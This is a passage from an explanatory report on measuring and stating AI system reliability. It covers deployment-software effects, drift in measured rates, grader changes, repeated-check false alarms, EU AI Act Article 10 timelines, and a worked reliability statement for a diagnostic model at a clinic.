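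Even the software that runs a model can affect its reliability. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) compared medical models running on a single processor with the same models spread over several. In one case, a model correctly labelled an image as an abdominal CT scan on a single processor but labelled the same image a chest X-ray when spread over several. The tiny rounding differences that can make an agent's repeated runs differ can also change the result of a close decision. The study searched for tiny changes to each image that would make the two setups disagree, and found them for 21% to 98% of images, depending on the model and the software. Because of that search, those figures don't measure how often the setups would disagree on ordinary patients' images.

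Users change as well. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so new patterns of use may not fully explain the variation. Either way, a rate measured in a model's first month may no longer be accurate in its fourth.

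A new grader can make a service look better or worse when nothing else has changed. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are failures every month. If the old grader catches 60% of them, it reports a rate of 1.2% one month. If a new grader catches 90%, it reports 1.8% the next. A manager who compared the two reports would think that failures had risen by half. Running the new grader on the first month's conversations would show that the failure rate had not changed.

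Regular checks can catch real changes, but frequent ones also cause false alarms. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Zhao therefore suggests light monitoring between fuller tests, with rules that account for repeated checks.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and biometrics. The European Commission's *Article 10* page states that this data must be relevant and representative. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people are meant to use the system, as far as the system's intended purpose requires.

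The requirement isn't in force yet. The general date had been 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Article 10 would have helped with the missing implants, since a supplier who intended A for patients with implants would need data that included them. It is less help with the mix of common and rare scans, because a supplier could collect plenty of both from the right kind of hospital and still publish a single accuracy figure that is wrong for clinic 2. The article governs data quality, and a clinic that wants to know its own failure rate still has to work it out.

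American guidance is less specific. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that evaluators can adapt to each application to assess the real-world effects of AI systems.

### Writing a reliability statement

A clinic that receives a reliability figure measured elsewhere has to judge whether its own conditions are similar enough to those where the figure was measured. Ratti and Zuchowski compare this to prescribing a drug. A trial shows that a drug works at a certain dose for certain patients, and a doctor needs those details to judge whether it will work for her patient. For a model, the details include its intended users, the hardware and software it ran on, and the source of its data. Even a scanner manufacturer's image processing can matter, because another manufacturer may process images differently.

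A statement about A in clinic 2, based on the random sample of 400 scans, might look like this.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, version 3, on the clinic's current scanner and software, with no human check |
| Use | Scans of adults referred to clinic 2 |
| Unit and failure | One scan; a failure is any diagnosis that a later laboratory test contradicts |
| Evidence | 400 scans drawn at random from January to March, none of them used to build or choose the model |
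| Result | 268 correct, or 67%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 72% |
| Results by group | Common scans: 76 of 80 correct; rare scans: 192 of 320 correct |
| Not covered | Children, and patients with metal implants |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model, the scanner or the laboratory test changes, or if rare scans fall below 70% or rise above 90% of the total |

The limits on the share of rare scans come from the results by group. When rare scans make up between 70% and 90% of the total, A's expected accuracy stays between 63.5% and 70.5%, which is within the interval the clinic has already accepted. Another clinic couldn't use the 67% figure, but it could weight the group results by its own mix of scans if its scans and definition of failure were similar.

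The statement should also give the accuracy that the clinic requires, ideally chosen before the test. If the clinic needs A to be right at least 65% of the time, this evidence is not enough. The estimate meets that requirement, but the interval extends down to 62%, which is the same problem as in the billing example. The clinic could then test A on more scans, send the rare ones to B, or decide not to use A.
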